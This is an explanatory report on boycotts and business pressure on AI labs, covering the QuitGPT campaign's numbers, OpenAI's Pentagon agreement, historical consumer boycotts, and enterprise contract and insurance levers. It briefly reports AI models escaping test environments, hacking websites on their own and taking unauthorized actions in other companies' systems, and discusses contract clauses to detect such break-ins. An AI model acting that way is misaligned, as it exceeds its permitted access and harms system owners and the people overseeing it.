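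Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcast host, had an even less direct interest in AI. After immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in January, he looked for a way to make technology executives use their influence with Trump. His campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (Stoller, 2026, *Your spend as a 'weapon'*).

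The two campaigns gave conflicting advice at first. QuitGPT directed people to Gemini, while Galloway told them to cancel their Google subscriptions. He also made an exception for Instagram because he needed it to publicize his campaign. QuitGPT's organizers say he later shifted his focus to ChatGPT, and the Resist and Unsubscribe website now recommends QuitGPT to anyone who wants to take only one action.

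### The weekend of the Pentagon agreement

On February 27, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified military networks. According to excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon could use the models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On its website, QuitGPT accused Altman of accepting a corrupt deal that would allow "killer robots and mass surveillance".

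QuitGPT's Instagram account quickly gained about 10,000 followers, and 30,000 Reddit users upvoted a post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By Saturday, Claude was the top app in Apple's US store.

The story suited a boycott unusually well. One company had apparently stood on principle, another had apparently taken its place within hours, and their products were similar enough that switching took a few minutes. Many people who had never heard of MAGA Inc. could follow the story.

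### How many people quit?

QuitGPT's published total rose from 17,000 to 4 million in about four months, but what it counted also changed.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who pledged that they had canceled or would cancel |
| February | 700,000 | People who had "committed to the boycott" |
| Late February, before the Pentagon agreement | 1.2 million | Apparently anyone who ticked any box on the website |
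| March 2 | 1.5 million | Cancellations, sign-ups and social media shares |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT and social media shares |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app usage data |

The 17,000 in TechRadar's report is the closest figure to a count of cancellations, but it includes people who had only promised to cancel. The next figure, 700,000, measured something broader. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) gives that total but also says that organizers claimed only tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions.

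A commenter on a forum post, *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, attributed the high total to the way the website counted people. Visitors could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had canceled, and a footnote suggested that ticking any of them was enough to be counted. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* and Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) later confirmed that sharing the boycott on social media also counted, so the 2.5 million could include people who kept using ChatGPT.

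As people repeated QuitGPT's numbers, they blurred the difference between joining the campaign and cancelling a subscription. The introduction to the Psst.org interview credits QuitGPT with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. In the interview itself, the organizers say that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition, and estimate that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure.

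By the organizers' numbers, about one in 22 of the people who joined canceled a subscription. The organizers may have calculated the 200,000 cancellations rather than counted them. The figure is exactly 5 percent of 4 million, and about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription.

Galloway calculated his results from page views. By the end of February, a ticker on his website showed $248 million in lost annual revenue across all the companies he had targeted. He assumed that 5 percent of page views led to cancellations worth $30 a month, which implies nearly 14 million page views and about 690,000 people canceling. If only 1 percent of views led to cancellations, the total would be about $50 million. Nobody had checked which rate was closer, and one person can view a page several times.

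Galloway told Stoller that people at the companies were discussing his campaign in product meetings and the cafeteria, but that it hadn't reached their boards.

### What the app data show

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates app use independently of both OpenAI and the campaigners. Its figures, which Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, sets out, show a sharp reaction over the weekend of February 28:

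| Measure for ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls, Saturday | Up 295% in a day |
| One-star reviews, Saturday | Up 775% in a day |
| US downloads, Saturday | Down 13% in a day |
| US daily app users, Saturday | Down 13% in a day |
| US daily app users, compared with a week earlier | Down 2% |
| US website visits, Sunday, compared with a week earlier | Down 17% |
| Daily app users worldwide, Monday | Up 3% in a day |

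The 295 percent figure became the most quoted statistic of the boycott, and the organizers have since claimed a rise of almost 600 percent. Lee's figure means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. It is a relative figure, so the number of deletions could still be very small if very few people normally delete ChatGPT. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so some of these people may have kept paying.

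The number of people still using the app is more informative, and it had barely fallen from the week before. Website visits fell more, and that drop is harder to dismiss, but the figure covers only one Sunday. Lee's data end on March 3, too early to show whether people came back.

Claude grew quickly from a small base. On March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue had risen 28 percent the previous Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. It had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

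Most of the decline in ChatGPT's market share, which campaigners also cite, came before the boycott. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that its share of US chatbot app use fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026. Over the same year, Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent and Grok's from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. Grok's rise especially weakens the idea that users were leaving for political reasons, since Musk was one of Trump's best-known backers.

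OpenAI's revenue also kept growing, from just over $20 billion a year in late 2025 to about $50 billion a year by November 2026, but these totals are too rough to show a boycott's effect.

### What a cancellation costs OpenAI

A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so OpenAI loses $240 in revenue for each person who cancels a subscription at that price and stays away for a year.

| Subscriptions canceled | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $50 billion |
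|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (the organizers' estimate) | $48 million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.5% |
| 2.5 million | $600 million | 1.2% |
| 4 million | $960 million | 1.9% |

The boycott would have cost OpenAI a larger share of its revenue at the start of the year, when the company was smaller. Its revenue was then $20 billion, so a million cancellations would have cost it 1.2 percent and 2.5 million would have cost it 3 percent, a loss that a chief executive would notice.

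However, fewer than 2.5 million people cancelled. According to Alberto, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March and roughly 50 million paying subscribers, or about one for every 18 weekly users. The next table starts with everyone in QuitGPT's March total and makes the assumptions more realistic one at a time. The return rate and the cost of serving free users are invented.

| Assumption added at each step | Net loss in a year |
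|---|---|
| All 2.5 million cancel a $20 subscription | $600 million |
| Only one in 18 was paying; the rest used the free version | $33 million |
| Half of them come back after three months | $21 million |
| Each free user had cost OpenAI 50 cents a month more than they brought in | $12 million |

The second step lowers the estimate most, and it may lower it too much. People who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are presumably more likely than the average user to have one. If half of the 2.5 million had been paying and none came back, OpenAI would have lost $300 million a year, or 0.6 percent of its November revenue. That loss is 25 times the last figure in the table, but still small relative to revenue.

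Boycotters who quit the free version may save OpenAI money, because they stop using computing power that the company pays for, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out. But OpenAI had begun showing ads to free users, so it may also lose some advertising revenue when they leave, and a growing audience helps it impress investors. Whether OpenAI gains or loses when a free user quits depends on numbers it doesn't publish.

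People who switch to another chatbot cost OpenAI as much as people who give up AI altogether, but they also give a competitor $240 a year. QuitGPT's organizers would count that as a success. It achieves nothing for someone who wants to slow AI down, because the money still pays for a frontier model. Switching could also fail on QuitGPT's own terms, since a subscriber who moved to Gemini in March to protest against the Pentagon agreement was paying Google, which signed a similar agreement in April.

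Bregman argues that these sums understate OpenAI's vulnerability. It was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026 and depended on investors who watched its subscriber numbers closely. If a small fall had frightened them, the damage could have been much greater than the lost subscription revenue.

The organizers said their 200,000 cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so this figure didn't come from a market price. They seem to have multiplied the $48 million in lost revenue by about 31, roughly the ratio of the company's valuation to its sales. The result is a bigger number, but it is about the same share of OpenAI's valuation as the lost revenue is of its sales. The cancellations could still have scared investors, but OpenAI's valuation was nearing $1.4 trillion by the fall.

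### Why OpenAI revised the agreement

The backlash won a change to the deal. Altman tried to answer thousands of questions about it on X, then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to rework it, according to Axios. On Monday, March 2, OpenAI published two new clauses. Under the first, its AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under the second, this includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies.

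The second clause closed a large gap in the original contract, which restricted only the monitoring of "private information". Axios explained that the original wording would have left the Pentagon free to analyze location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and other military intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

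Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the new wording on surveillance "a significant improvement" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

Bullock also pointed out that the revision did nothing about autonomous weapons. The contract stops OpenAI's models from independently directing such weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Beyond that, OpenAI relies on safeguards such as keeping its models in the cloud. QuitGPT had demanded a refusal on both surveillance and weapons, and it got most of what it wanted on surveillance but nothing new on weapons.

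Public anger almost certainly caused the revision, though it is harder to say whose anger mattered. OpenAI reopened an agreement it had just announced, and Altman admitted that he had rushed it.

The evidence is strongest for pressure from staff. Altman made that admission in a message to employees and only later shared it publicly. Many employees had signed the letter supporting Anthropic's position, and one research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, had posted that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them.

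The new wording also addresses a technical objection. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees about purchased data in its own talks, and critics of OpenAI's deal had questioned whether its terms protected civil liberties. QuitGPT's complaint about mass surveillance was much more general, so OpenAI seems to have been responding to people who had read the terms closely as well as to the size of the campaign.

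Customers may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI can see its cancellations as they happen, so Altman knew far more about them that weekend than Sensor Tower did. He would also have seen Claude pass ChatGPT in the App Store, which gave reporters an easy way to show that the public was taking Anthropic's side. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters can't have contributed, because it was on March 3, the day after the company published the new clauses.

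The Pentagon also had little reason to refuse. It had just cut off Anthropic and needed another supplier, and it had said all along that it did not intend to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The concession, like KAIST's promise about autonomous weapons, came quickly partly because the side making it could say it was giving up nothing.

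It is much less clear whether the new clauses have had any effect. When OpenAI published them, Axios' sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed them. Later documents showed how hard it is for outsiders to check such agreements. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a version of an OpenAI contract that The Intercept had obtained by suing the government. This version called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. A separate document indicated that both sides had accepted that version on February 6, three weeks before the agreement on classified networks.

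OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that answer. This dispute is about a different clause from the ones added in March. But if a lawsuit can't establish which version the parties signed, a customer who canceled in February has no good way to find out whether the surveillance clauses are in force.

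### From subscribers to students

When Psst.org asked QuitGPT's organizers what they had concretely achieved, they mentioned the uninstalls, the cancellations, a rally, some resignations at OpenAI and Altman's admission that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. They did not claim that OpenAI had met any of their demands. Apart from the surveillance clauses, the closest OpenAI came to meeting one was Brockman's decision not to make a second donation to Leading the Future. OpenAI's staff probably influenced that decision more than QuitGPT did.

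In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, the campaign issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy" algorithm, which takes short-term gains and ignores later consequences. The campaign was also turning to young people. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* described the campaign as unlikely to slow the spread of AI by itself. High school students in a conservative Minnesota town handed out flyers at a protest and began planning clubs at other schools, and Berkeley students organized a QuitGPT rave. Organizers were also active at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and several other universities.

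The most promising effort may be a petition at the University of Edinburgh, where one person collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. That is about as much as 4,200 individual subscribers pay. The university also has to decide publicly, so everyone will know whether the petition worked, whereas nobody can tell whether 500 people who promise to delete an app have done it.

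### A boycott over safety

Gary Marcus called for a different kind of boycott on September 9, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he quoted Evan Hubinger's warning from the same week and concluded that AI companies were knowingly doing something very dangerous without the public's consent. He had also lost faith in the government, which he thought was too close to the industry to act, so he saw a boycott as a last resort.

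Marcus does not share Hubinger's fear of extinction, because he thinks humans are too numerous, varied and resilient for machines to wipe them all out. He worries about lesser catastrophes, such as engineered diseases, wars started or worsened by AI-written disinformation, and attacks on power and water systems. He considers current models unreliable and objects that companies have connected them to the internet anyway. He contrasts them with older kinds of AI, such as search engines and route planners, which have never broken out of a test environment or hacked a website on their own.

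He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions. He would lift the boycott once they "get their house in order". He responds to the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the US should make a deal with it.

This boycott would avoid QuitGPT's biggest weakness, because people who give up generative AI altogether don't move their spending to another frontier lab. But it is also much harder to join. QuitGPT asked people to swap one chatbot for another that was about as good, while Marcus asks them to go without a tool that many now use for work or study. His boycott therefore fails both parts of Bregman's rule that a boycott should be narrow and easy.

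A boycott of every AI lab also gives companies little reason to compete on safety, because a lab that spends a year making its models more reliable loses as much business as one that doesn't, at least until the boycott ends.

Someone also has to decide when the labs have improved enough for a boycott to end. QuitGPT's supporters can check campaign finance records to see whether an executive has donated again, but they can't look up whether a model is trustworthy, and the labs can always point to some improvement. Marcus's later proposal that independent scientists review models before release would help, because a boycott could then demand that a company submit its next model for review and publish the result, and end when the company did so.

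## When have consumer boycotts worked in other industries?

In the United States, roughly a quarter of the boycotts that reach the national press win a concession. Most of them barely reduce the company's sales. A few have reduced sales greatly, but the companies that lost the most customers did not always change their conduct.

### How often boycotts succeed

In an early count, *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985), the psychologist Monroe Friedman identified 90 boycotts and judged that about 27 percent had at least partly achieved their aims.

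Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied 133 boycotts of listed companies from 1990 to 2005, with 189 targets (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*). His research assistants found them by searching five national newspapers for the word "boycott". About 25 percent won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

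Both researchers defined success generously. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the ad and announced plans to spend 35 percent more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing the ad alone would have counted as a concession, just as a costly change to a factory would.

King (2008) found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that companies were more likely to give in to a boycott when it got heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had already been declining. Companies whose sales had been falling before the boycott were also more likely to give in. The number of people who joined mattered less. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King told the Institute for Policy Research for *Do Boycotts Work?* He said this is partly because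 people keep buying what they are used to and partly because many boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers.

Investors react to boycotts, though usually not by much. King compared each company's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. Over the two days after a boycott began, the average target lost about 0.5 percent, or $500 million for a company worth $100 billion. Companies with plenty of spare cash or an excellent reputation lost less at first. But a boycott of a highly admired company got 4.4 times as much further coverage as a boycott of an unranked one, and share prices fell more as coverage built up. Some of that fall may have come from investors' worries about the scandal itself rather than the boycott.

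Companies can also respond to bad publicity without conceding anything. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found that companies publicized their good works more after a boycott began, especially when the boycott got a lot of press. This publicity costs less than changing a policy, and it lets a company avoid discussing the complaint.

### The boycotts nobody counted

The 25 percent success rate applies only to boycotts that national newspapers covered. If three others failed unreported for every boycott in King's sample, the real success rate would be about 6 percent. King defends his method by arguing that a boycott nobody hears about has little chance of hurting its target. That is a good reason to study prominent boycotts, but someone starting a boycott can't know whether it will become prominent.

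Newspapers also miss some successes. The economists Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad write in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (LSE USAPP blog, 2018) that many companies grant minor demands before activists begin a boycott. Those cases never enter the data, even though the threat worked.

Press reports of boycotts can also be wrong. Garrett (1987), in *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, tried to contact both sides in 38 boycotts that newspapers and magazines had reported. In three cases, the company and the supposed organizers told him there had been no boycott. He couldn't find the organizers of five others.

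Boycotts may also work less often today than the old rate suggests. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT News, 2017) reports that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007. Social media has since made boycotts much easier to call for, and the public can't pay attention to them all. King said in 2017 that companies might now do better to wait until people lost interest.

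### Nestlé and Shell

In 1977, American activists began a boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. They objected to free samples and to saleswomen dressed like nurses, which encouraged mothers to stop breastfeeding. Many of those mothers had no clean water to mix with the powder, or over-diluted it to make it last. Nestlé didn't sell formula in the United States at the time, so boycotters there gave up its coffee and chocolate instead.

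The campaign spread to other countries, and in 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code restricting how companies could market formula. The vote was 118 to 1, with the United States opposed. Nestlé said the next year that it would follow the code in developing countries and set up a commission, chaired by the former US senator Edmund Muskie, to investigate complaints. In January 1984 the company reached an agreement with the boycott's organizers covering warnings on labels, educational materials, gifts to health workers and free supplies to hospitals. The organizers then ended the boycott.

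Nobody has a good estimate of how much the boycott cost Nestlé in sales. The evidence for its influence is the order of events and the match between the boycotters' demands and the agreement Nestlé negotiated directly with them. The WHO code probably mattered too, but the boycott had helped put formula marketing on the WHO's agenda.

The first Nestlé boycott won a detailed agreement after seven years, but campaigners resumed the boycott in 1988, accusing the company of still giving hospitals large amounts of free formula. Egorov and Harstad treat Nestlé as an example of failure, because more than a decade of boycotts in the 1980s and 1990s had little success until regulators stepped in. That describes the second boycott better than the first.

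In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace organized protests and a boycott, and at one point sales at Shell's German stations fell by 40 percent. Shell abandoned the plan within weeks, even though governments had supported it. Greenpeace later apologized for greatly overestimating how much oil was left on the platform, so a boycott can succeed even when its organizers have important facts wrong.

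Egorov and Harstad attribute the difference between the Shell and Nestlé boycotts to competition. A driver who boycotts Shell can buy almost identical fuel at the next station. That makes the boycott easy to join and expensive for Shell, which has thin profit margins and may never get the driver back. Nestlé had a stronger market position. Their explanation leaves out a difference in the demands. Shell had to change its plan for one platform, while Nestlé had to change how it sold a product in dozens of countries.

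### Nike's suppliers in Indonesia

The best evidence that pressure improved the lives of the people it was meant to help comes from the 1990s campaigns against Nike and other sportswear companies. Activists accused the brands of buying from factories that paid very little and treated workers badly. Ethical Consumer, a British group that took part in the campaign, says Indonesian trade unions were among those who called for a boycott of Nike.

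In *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied how the campaigns affected wages in Indonesia. They tracked wages before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the industries and districts activists had targeted, and compared them with wages at similar plants elsewhere. The campaigns led to large real wage increases at the targeted plants, beyond what growth in the wider economy would explain.

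An earlier version of the study, Harrison and Scorse's *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), found that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50 percent. The campaigns account for only part of that increase, because Indonesia also raised its minimum wage sharply in these years.

Harrison and Scorse found no significant job losses from the activism. Economists had worried that higher wages would cost workers their jobs, and the minimum wage did reduce unskilled employment. Targeted plants invested less and made lower profits, and the smaller ones were more likely to close. In the 2004 version of the paper, new jobs at the surviving plants made up for the jobs lost to closures. Rising demand for clothes and shoes helped the factories absorb the cost, so the same campaign might have done more harm in a recession.

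These results measure the effect of the whole anti-sweatshop movement, which also used press investigations and political lobbying, so they can't show how much came from people refusing to buy shoes. But the campaigns clearly changed the conduct they targeted. Most of the wage data come from before May 1998, when Nike's founder, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages" and promised a higher minimum age for workers and cleaner air in factories, but not higher pay.

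### Bud Light and Tesla

Bud Light lost customers much faster than Nike did. In April 2023, the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer in an Instagram video, and many conservatives stopped buying it. The marketing researchers Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28 percent lower than in the same months of earlier years. Modelo Especial overtook Bud Light as the best-selling beer in the US. The brewer, Anheuser-Busch InBev, reported that its US revenue fell 10.5 percent in the second quarter.

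Bud Light had been declining for years before the boycott, so lower sales than in earlier years would not by themselves show that the boycott worked. But the brand had never before lost a quarter of its sales in a few weeks, and no other event that spring could plausibly explain the drop.

The boycotters had no organization and no agreed list of demands, so it is hard to judge how much the company conceded. It put two marketing executives on leave, and its US chief said it had never meant to join a debate that divides people. Mulvaney said the company never contacted her during the months of abuse that followed. Bud Light then moved toward sports and country music in its advertising. People who wanted the company to stop working with transgender influencers largely got what they wanted, but many didn't return as customers. The company's retreat also angered gay and transgender customers,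 some of whom began their own boycott.

Tesla may have lost even more. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States, or 67 to 83 percent more, if Elon Musk's politics had not driven buyers away. The estimate covers October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, through April 2025. The paper uses monthly registrations of new vehicles in each county and compares how sales changed in Democratic and Republican counties as Musk became more partisan. It also estimates that other companies sold 17 to 22 percent more electric and hybrid vehicles as a result.

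Industry analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were skeptical. Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars. The study implies that without Musk's political activity it would have averaged around a million a year. Kenneth Gillingham, who co-wrote the study, replied that Tesla could have produced that many. Still, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Comparing counties shows how far sales in Democratic areas fell behind, but turning that gap into a national total requires assumptions about what everyone would have bought if Musk had stayed out of politics.

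Most of this loss wasn't the result of an organized boycott. Protests at Tesla showrooms began in earnest in February 2025, near the end of the period, after Musk had started cutting government agencies for President Trump. Many earlier buyers probably just chose another car because they had come to dislike him.

Musk changed his conduct somewhat. Tesla investors had pleaded with him to spend less time in government, according to Fortune (2025). In April, after Tesla reported a steep fall in profit, he said he would cut back. He left his government post at the end of May, about when his appointment was due to run out anyway. He stayed in politics, announcing in July that he would start his own party. The boycotters may have helped to shorten his time in government, but they did not stop him from using his money and fame for political ends.

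### When a boycott helps its target

A boycott can also attract new customers to the company. In July 2020, Robert Unanue, the chief executive of Goya Foods, said at the White House that Americans were "truly blessed" to have Trump as president. Critics called for a boycott of Goya's beans and other Latin American foods. Trump's supporters answered with a buycott, in which people buy from a company to reward it.

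Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu used household purchase records to see which side had more effect, as Kellogg Insight describes in *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* Most social media posts supported the boycott, but Goya's sales rose by about 22 percent. Many of the extra sales were to people in strongly Republican areas who hadn't bought the brand before. Latino customers, who bought the most Goya products, mostly kept buying them. The increase was gone within three weeks, and Unanue refused to apologize.

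The boycott therefore won no concession and did not reduce sales. Anyone counting posts would have been wrong about which side was winning, which is a good reason to distrust the social media shares in QuitGPT's totals. The researchers warned in an article for Imperial College London that other brands might see different results. Bud Light is one example, because many of its regular drinkers were among its angriest critics.

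Sales data can be hard to interpret, and economists disagree about whether Americans' 2003 boycott of French wine, over France's opposition to the Iraq war, reduced sales. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie found that sales fell by 26 percent at the worst point, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* (2010). Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz argued that the effect disappeared after they accounted for the holiday season and a decline that had already begun. Either way, the boycott targeted winemakers for a decision that only the French government could reverse.

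### Which of these features do chatbots share?

| Target | How easily could customers switch? | What did critics want? | What did the target do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Very easily | A different plan for one platform | Gave in within weeks |
| Nestlé | Fairly easily, but it had many brands | Limits on marketing formula | Agreed after seven years; campaigners said it broke its word |
| Nike | Easily, though rivals used similar factories | Better pay and conditions | Wages at suppliers rose; Nike later tightened its rules |
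| Bud Light | Very easily | No agreed demand | Retreated from the promotion |
| Tesla | Less easily, since people rarely buy cars | Musk out of government | Musk left his post but stayed in politics |
| Goya | Easily, except for loyal customers | Mainly an apology | Refused |

Easy switching helps explain which companies lost sales, but not which ones gave in. Goya could have apologized without spending any money, but it didn't, perhaps because an apology would have offended its new supporters. Garrett (1985), in *The Effectiveness of Marketing Policy Boycotts*, studied 21 boycotts and found that companies were less likely to change a policy their managers were strongly committed to. Nike's suppliers made an expensive change even though Nike had lost far less than a quarter of its customers.

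The economist Philippe Delacote describes a boycott as a war of attrition in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts* (2011). Customers go without something they like, the company goes without their money, and whichever side can bear its loss longer wins. Each customer is also tempted to keep buying and let others boycott. Customers can hold out more easily if they have a good substitute, and the company has less reason to hold out if the concession would cost it little. Delacote adds that people must be able to tell which products to avoid. Boycotts of cosmetics tested on animals suffer because shoppers would have to carry a list of several hundred companies.

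ChatGPT is a good target by most of these standards. Nearly everyone knows the brand. The market has only a few large companies, which would normally protect them from boycotts, but their products are close substitutes. QuitGPT also had celebrity support, which was associated with about four times as much press coverage in King's data.

However, subscriptions protect OpenAI because they renew until the customer cancels, whereas beer drinkers choose a brand each time they buy. Chatbot use is also mostly private, while someone who orders a Bud Light or drives a Tesla may have to explain it to friends. OpenAI's sales were also growing quickly, whereas sales had fallen at the companies most likely to give in to boycotts.

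The cost of conceding depends on the demand. QuitGPT's demands about donations and surveillance were fairly cheap to meet, like those Shell and Toyota granted. Slowing the development of new models would cost OpenAI much more, so in Delacote's terms, the company might lose less by enduring even a long boycott than by giving in.

Easy switching is less useful to people who want to slow AI down, because their money usually goes to another frontier lab. Shell's critics didn't have this problem, because drivers who bought fuel elsewhere weren't paying another company to sink a platform. Nike is the closest comparison. Its customers could easily switch to Reebok or Adidas, but those shoes came from similar Indonesian factories. Activists targeted several brands at once, and Harrison and Scorse found wage increases across the targeted plants, not only at Nike's suppliers.

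## Can business customers demand safer AI?

Businesses that buy AI have far more power over the labs than individual subscribers do. In 2026, they objected to an Anthropic safety rule because it put their own data at risk, and they made the company rework it within three months. Companies push hard against risks to themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to protect everyone else.

### What a large customer is worth

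More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Together the 11,900 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the company's revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That averages about $2.2 million each, as much as 9,000 people pay in a year for $20 monthly subscriptions. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

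Consumers supplied 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but by August businesses were supplying more than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so by Sacra's figures, its contracts at the end of September guaranteed only $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than it took in during the third quarter.

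Large companies can also put their safety demands in writing, and their lawyers and security engineers can check a lab's answers. A bank that spends $10 million a year on AI can refuse to sign a contract until the lab answers its questions, which a single subscriber can't do.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Buyers usually start with a security questionnaire about how a supplier stores data, who can see it and what happens after a breach. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a standard version for AI suppliers. Questionnaires are cheap and can expose an obvious gap, but suppliers fill them in themselves, and most questions concern the customer's data rather than what the model might do to other people.

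Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, adds an outside check. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI, make named people responsible for them and review the results regularly, and an independent auditor confirms that it does so. The auditor checks the company's procedures but does not test whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, but in 2026 its models took unauthorized actions in other companies' systems.

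Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic alone decides how sensitive to make the guardrails on its most powerful models, with no real public oversight. The research firm advises companies to run their own controls for anything they need to detect or block.

### How a contract clause would work

A contract can turn an answer on a questionnaire into an obligation. A clause about incidents might read:

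> The supplier will notify the customer within 72 hours of learning that any of its models, in testing or in use, has entered a computer system without the owner's permission. If it does not, the customer may end this contract at once and recover prepaid fees, with no further minimum payments due.

Suppose a customer has promised to spend $30 million over three years and has spent $10 million so far. The supplier discovers a break-in but doesn't tell the customer for three weeks. The customer can now leave without paying the remaining $20 million, or threaten to leave unless it gets better terms.

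Without the second sentence of the clause, the customer would probably get nothing. Courts generally award damages for the loss a broken contract caused, and a customer whose own systems were untouched has lost little or nothing. Courts also tend to reject penalties far larger than the likely loss. A right to leave avoids both problems because the customer doesn't have to prove any harm.

The customer would still have to find out about the break-in. It could ask for the right to send in an auditor, but a lab with thousands of large customers won't let each of them search its records. A single independent auditor reporting to all of them would be more practical. Liability clauses offer limited compensation because suppliers commonly cap what they owe at about a year's fees. A customer that pays $2 million a year could recover only about $2 million after a $50 million accident.

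A business that buys AI through a reseller still depends on the lab that made it. Many companies get Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services have their own security controls, but these resellers don't train the model and can't waive Anthropic's rules. When Anthropic began keeping customers' data in June 2026, it applied the rule on all three companies' platforms. Anthropic also still gets paid for sales through resellers, and Sacra notes that it counts the full price of these sales as its own revenue.

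### What insurers could add

Insurers can press companies by refusing to cover them or by charging more. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A company whose insurer uses these clauses has to bear those losses itself or buy separate cover, so it has more reason to ask its AI supplier for compensation or proof of testing.

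A few insurers offer that separate cover with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, audits AI agents against its own standard and insures those that pass. This could work as fire insurance did for factories, whose owners installed sprinklers partly to get lower premiums.

Insurance works best for frequent losses of limited size, and insurers have the least reason to guard against the worst outcomes. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover pays the same $50 million whether an accident costs $60 million or $60 billion, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance, according to Sacra.

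### The fight over Anthropic's data rule

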